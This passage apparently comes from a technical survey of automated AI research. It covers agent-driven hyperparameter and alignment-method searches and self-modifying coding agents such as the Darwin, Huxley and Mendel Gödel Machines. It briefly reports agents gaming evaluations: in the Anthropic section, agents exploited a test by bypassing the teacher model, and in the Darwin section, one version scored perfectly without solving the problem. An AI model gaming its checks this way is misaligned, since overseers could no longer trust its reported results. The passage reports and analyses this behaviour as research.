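| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

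TPE and CMA-ES use earlier results to decide which settings to try next. Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model, which receives the state of the CMA-ES search and may replace the settings CMA-ES proposes in 30 per cent of the trials.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to classical methods without closing it. For Opus 4.6, however, the gap to TPE is 0.0002, about a tenth of the standard error of the difference, so the two are effectively tied. The agent limited to the 14 settings clearly did worse, barely improving on the starting point. The evidence that Centaur with Opus 4.6 beats TPE is stronger, since its lead is about twice the standard error, but it comes from only three runs.

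They also argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying diverse settings. But a failed run takes less than 30 seconds, and random search completed about 250 runs, compared with 282 for TPE. Completing a ninth fewer runs can't explain much of the difference in scores. The failures more likely show that a method hasn't learned which settings work.

The comparison shows which method best optimises a five-minute run. Ferreira and colleagues did not test the winning settings on larger models or in longer runs, where the ranking might change. They also gave the agents no access to papers or other tools, and models newer than Opus 4.6 might do better.

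### From small models to a production model

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search for training methods that did include a test at production scale. The problem was to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

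The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60 per cent, a ceiling of 80 per cent and a student score of 70 per cent, the PGR is 0.5.

The search used small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

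Anthropic then tested the two best methods on held-out tasks. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse, so it was a false pass for coding.

The best method closed nearly the whole gap on small models, but it gave no statistically significant improvement when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic notes that this was an early trial of a single idea with a simple scoring method. The production test changed the model, its size and the training system together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Anthropic says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and suggests using several models and datasets in the search.

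Some agents also exploited the test. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and made the student choose that answer without using the teacher. The team detected and disqualified such entries.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. This time each search targeted one of ten faults, such as deception or flattery of the user, using several public benchmarks for that fault. It also excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods worked on held-out benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used in the search. They transferred better than the methods found in April, but the increase in model size was modest.

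For a production-scale model, the team skipped the small proxy and had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training methods directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The best method needed only about 2,000 training examples. Searching directly on the large model was practical because the team tested so few candidates. However, the benchmarks are still a proxy for how the model behaves in use, and the team did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training.

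## Self-modifying coding agents judged on a few tasks

A self-modifying coding agent is both a candidate and the program that writes new candidates, roles that were separate in the searches described so far. It directs a language model to read, write and run code, and because it is itself made of code, it can write its own successor. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a system that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Nobody can prove this for a typical change to a coding agent, so recent systems test each new version on programming tasks instead.

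### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start from a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The language model inside the agent never changes, only the code around it. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
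3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The search tests this child on programming tasks. A child that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

A version with score $s$ and $n$ working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

Every version always has some chance of being picked. With no children, a version that solves 50 per cent of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20 per cent has a weight of 0.047, so the better version is about ten times as likely to be picked. Its first working child halves its weight, and by the ninth the two versions are about equally likely to be picked, if the weaker one still has no children.

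### From 10 tasks to 200

The main run used SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software-repair tasks. It produced 80 child agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the search tested most agents on only a few tasks, in stages much like AlphaEvolve's cascade. The table's costs for 10 and 200 tasks assume the same price per task.

| Tasks so far | Which versions get this far | Software projects | Cost per version |
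|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | Django | $58 |
| 60 | Those that can still edit code | Django (35), Sphinx (25) | $350 |
| 200 | Those above 40% on the 60 tasks and among the archive's top two | Django (153), Sphinx (25), Astropy (22) | $1,170 |

About 51 per cent of the children could still edit code. If all of these went on to 60 tasks, the first two stages would cost about $16,600 for 80 children. Testing all 80 would cost $28,000 on 60 tasks each, or $93,000 on 200 tasks each. The first hurdle is fairly safe because it mainly removes versions that no longer work.

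The second benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in six languages. Its first hurdle was stricter, as a version had to solve more than 40 per cent of its first 10 tasks before it could try 50 more. Polyglot tests cost only about $5 per 60 tasks because they used a cheaper model. Giving all 80 children the extra 50 tasks would have cost at most about $330, so the hurdle saved little money relative to the risk of rejecting a good version after only 10 tasks.

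### The noise in a ten-task score

If a version solves each task with probability $p$, its score on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Tasks | Standard error at $p = 0.2$ | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 15.8 points |
| 60 | 5.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |

The best version found on Polyglot solves 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark. A version with that chance of solving each of the first ten tasks would solve the required five only 16 per cent of the time, so most equally good versions would fail unless those tasks are easier than average.

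A version that fails this hurdle can stay in the archive, but its chance of becoming a parent then depends on its ten-task score. A version with a true success rate of 30 per cent has a 38 per cent chance of solving two or fewer of the ten tasks and a 35 per cent chance of solving four or more. The parent formula gives a score of four nearly six times the weight of a score of two.

Every version is tested on the same tasks, so a hard task lowers all the scores. The binomial formula treats the tasks as a fresh random sample each time, and so overstates the noise in comparisons between versions. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the public logs of these runs. In one SWE-bench run without an archive, the change in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and at least part of that was probably real change. For two independent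 60-task scores near 20 per cent, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 7.3 points from noise alone.

Using the same tasks still leaves bias. All ten tasks in the first SWE-bench stage come from Django, so a version that happens to suit Django has an advantage every time.

### Gains and transfer

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best version solved 50.0 per cent, up from 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0 per cent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect after choosing the highest of many noisy scores.

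Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved agents with other language models and on the benchmark they had not seen:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
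| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred very well, doing almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent transferred much less. With either Claude model, it solved only about three more of the 225 tasks than the starting agent, a difference that could easily be luck. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

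Zhang and colleagues report that, in an experiment with a different objective, one version reached a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

### Why a correct score can pick the wrong parent

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a version's score to estimate both how well it codes now and how good its descendants will be. Zhang and colleagues justify this with what they call a key assumption, that a better coder should also be better at improving itself because modifying an agent is a coding task.

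Suppose version A solves 50 per cent of all relevant tasks and version B solves 45 per cent. A's code is so tangled that most changes break something, and its best descendant also solves 50 per cent. B has a simple design that is easy to extend, and its best descendant solves 60 per cent. A search that ranks versions by their current scores will build on A instead of B, even if it measures those scores perfectly.

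This error differs from poor transfer, in which a proxy test ranks versions wrongly for the target task and a larger or more varied test can correct the ranking. Here the ranking is already right, and testing A and B on a thousand more tasks would only confirm it. Identifying the better parent requires testing their descendants or finding some other sign of how easily each version can improve. The same problem can arise in any evolutionary search, but it may be worse here because the parent also writes the change.

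An ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine gives some evidence that the top scorer is not always the best parent. When the search always modified the highest-scoring version, it reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 50.0 and 38.0 under the usual rule for choosing parents. Three runs of the usual rule on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably real. But always choosing the top scorer also means repeatedly choosing any version that scored well by luck, and the ablation can't separate that effect from the possibility that the best version is a poor parent.

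### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, propose judging a version by its lineage. They call a version together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. A version's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected quality of the best version its clade will contain when the search ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

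Here $C(a)$ is the final clade of version $a$, and $U$ is the share of tasks a version solves. This form assumes the search can identify the best version at the end. The paper proves that a system with exact knowledge of CMP could act as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final version matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the search budget and every modification uses the same amount of it. The theorem doesn't show that any practical estimate of CMP is accurate.

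Their estimate is simple. It adds up all the tests taken by the version and its descendants so far and calculates the share passed:

| | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 25 of 60 | 55 of 120 (46%) |
| Version B | 25 of 60 (42%) | 35 of 60 | 60 of 120 (50%) |

A scores higher than B, but B has the better clade. The method can judge a version with no children only by its own score, so it can correct a bad choice of parent only after some children exist.

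The algorithm treats creating a version and testing one as separate decisions:

1. If $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of versions, where $N$ is the number of tests so far, the search creates a new version. Otherwise it runs a test.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random success rate for each version from a beta distribution based on the clade's passes and failures. The version with the highest draw becomes the parent.
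3. To choose which version to test, it does the same with each version's own passes and failures, then gives the winner a single task.
4. At the end, it returns the version with the best record, with an allowance for how few tests some versions have taken.

The random draws, known as Thompson sampling, give uncertain versions a chance of being chosen. In the example, B would beat A in about 74 per cent of draws at the start. The search narrows the distributions as its budget runs out, so with a tenth of the budget left, B would beat A in about 98 per cent of draws.

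After 800 tests, the first rule allows about 55 versions, or roughly 15 tests each. Testing every version on 60 tasks would cover only 13 versions. The search can also drop a version after a few failures and return to it later.

Early scores still make new versions look better than they are, because several tests run at once and easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many versions pass all of their first ten tests, after which their scores fell. This bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

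### How well lineages predict

To check the estimate, the team ran three methods and recorded the best score among each version's descendants. They then correlated that score with the number each method uses to choose parents. The third method, SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), always modifies the best version so far. In the weighted columns, versions with more tests count for more.

| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
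|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin (own score) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley (clade) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The team left the version's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant out of the clade estimate, so the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict. In the normal model of hurdles, choosing the top tenth of parents by a guide with a correlation of 0.29 raises the quality of their best descendants by 0.5 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.78 raises it by 1.4. But without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead over SICA on SWE-bench is small.

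Noise could explain much of the weak correlation between a version's own score and its descendants' quality. Suppose true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and each 60-task score has an error of 6.5. Even if true success rates predicted the descendants' quality perfectly, the measured scores would correlate with it at only 0.61, and noise in the descendants' scores would lower this further. A clade pools many more tests, so it would be the better guide even if all versions were equally easy to improve. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage, but it weakens their case that good coders are often poor parents. Testing parents on several hundred tasks each would help separate the two explanations.

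### Results with equal numbers of tests

Each method started from the same agent and could use 800 tests:

| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | failed early | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on each benchmark. The binomial standard error of the difference on SWE-bench is about 9 points. The true error is smaller because the tasks are shared, but the lead is still weak evidence of better agents. The saving in CPU-hours is much clearer, though part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish, rather than from choosing better parents.

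A larger run, with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the success rate from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, or 41 more tasks solved. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the improved agent scored 40.1 per cent and the starting agent 34.8, so the agent kept most of its gain. There was no comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine at this scale.

### Reanalyses and successors in 2026

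In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, high-scoring parent agents did not produce larger improvements than low-scoring ones and, if anything, produced slightly smaller ones. This challenges the idea that better coders make better changes. On SWE-bench, the average change raised the score by 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 across 39 children, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. A typical change fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

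Parents that scored 10 points higher had children that scored about 6.5 points higher on average. A version's own score is therefore useful for choosing parents, at least when looking one generation ahead.

He also simulated the search with changes that had no effect on average. The best score in a typical simulated run was 51 per cent, compared with 50 in the real one, so selecting lucky changes would be enough to produce the whole rise. The simulation used figures from the real run, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. Self-modification may still have helped in another way, since versions that modified themselves produced working children more often than a fixed editor did.

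*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested parents more directly by giving existing agents the same procedure for producing children. In all four groups, the highest-scoring agent was not the one whose children improved on it the most on average. This only partly supports the Huxley-Gödel Machine's argument, because a high scorer has less room to improve and is more likely to have had a lucky score, and its children may still be the best in absolute terms. With five agents per group, the same result would occur 41 per cent of the time even if score and improvement were unrelated.

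The study also replayed the decisions about which new agents to keep and found that stricter rules can reject useful ones. Each of the 16 evolved agents also failed some tasks that its starting agent could solve, even when its overall score rose.

The older parent rule remains in use. *RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves agents' policies for designing optimizers, replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the archive's median score, so the midpoint rises as the population's scores improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) predicts the value of a code change before running it, using the parent's success rate and eight features of the change. In one comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, its method matched what the paper calls Huxley-Gödel selection. But that version uses only each agent's own test results, not its descendants', so the comparison doesn't test the clade estimate.

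Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the clade rule and try to improve the changes instead. The parent sees its attempts at two different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task, rather than a single failure. They compared this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving each 200 tests and 24 modifications:

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
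| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The rerun confirms that the Huxley-Gödel Machine can improve an agent on the tasks it searches with. But its large gain on Polyglot hardly transferred to the other two benchmarks, so choosing parents by their lineage's record doesn't prevent false passes. That record comes from the same tasks as each version's own score, so a lineage that adapts to those tasks will look productive.

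The Mendel results are better on every test, but they too come from few runs. With the comparison between lineages removed, Mendel's score on Polyglot fell to 74.6 per cent. This is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9, even though the reduced system still had one kind of evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks. Differences of a few points between single runs are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.
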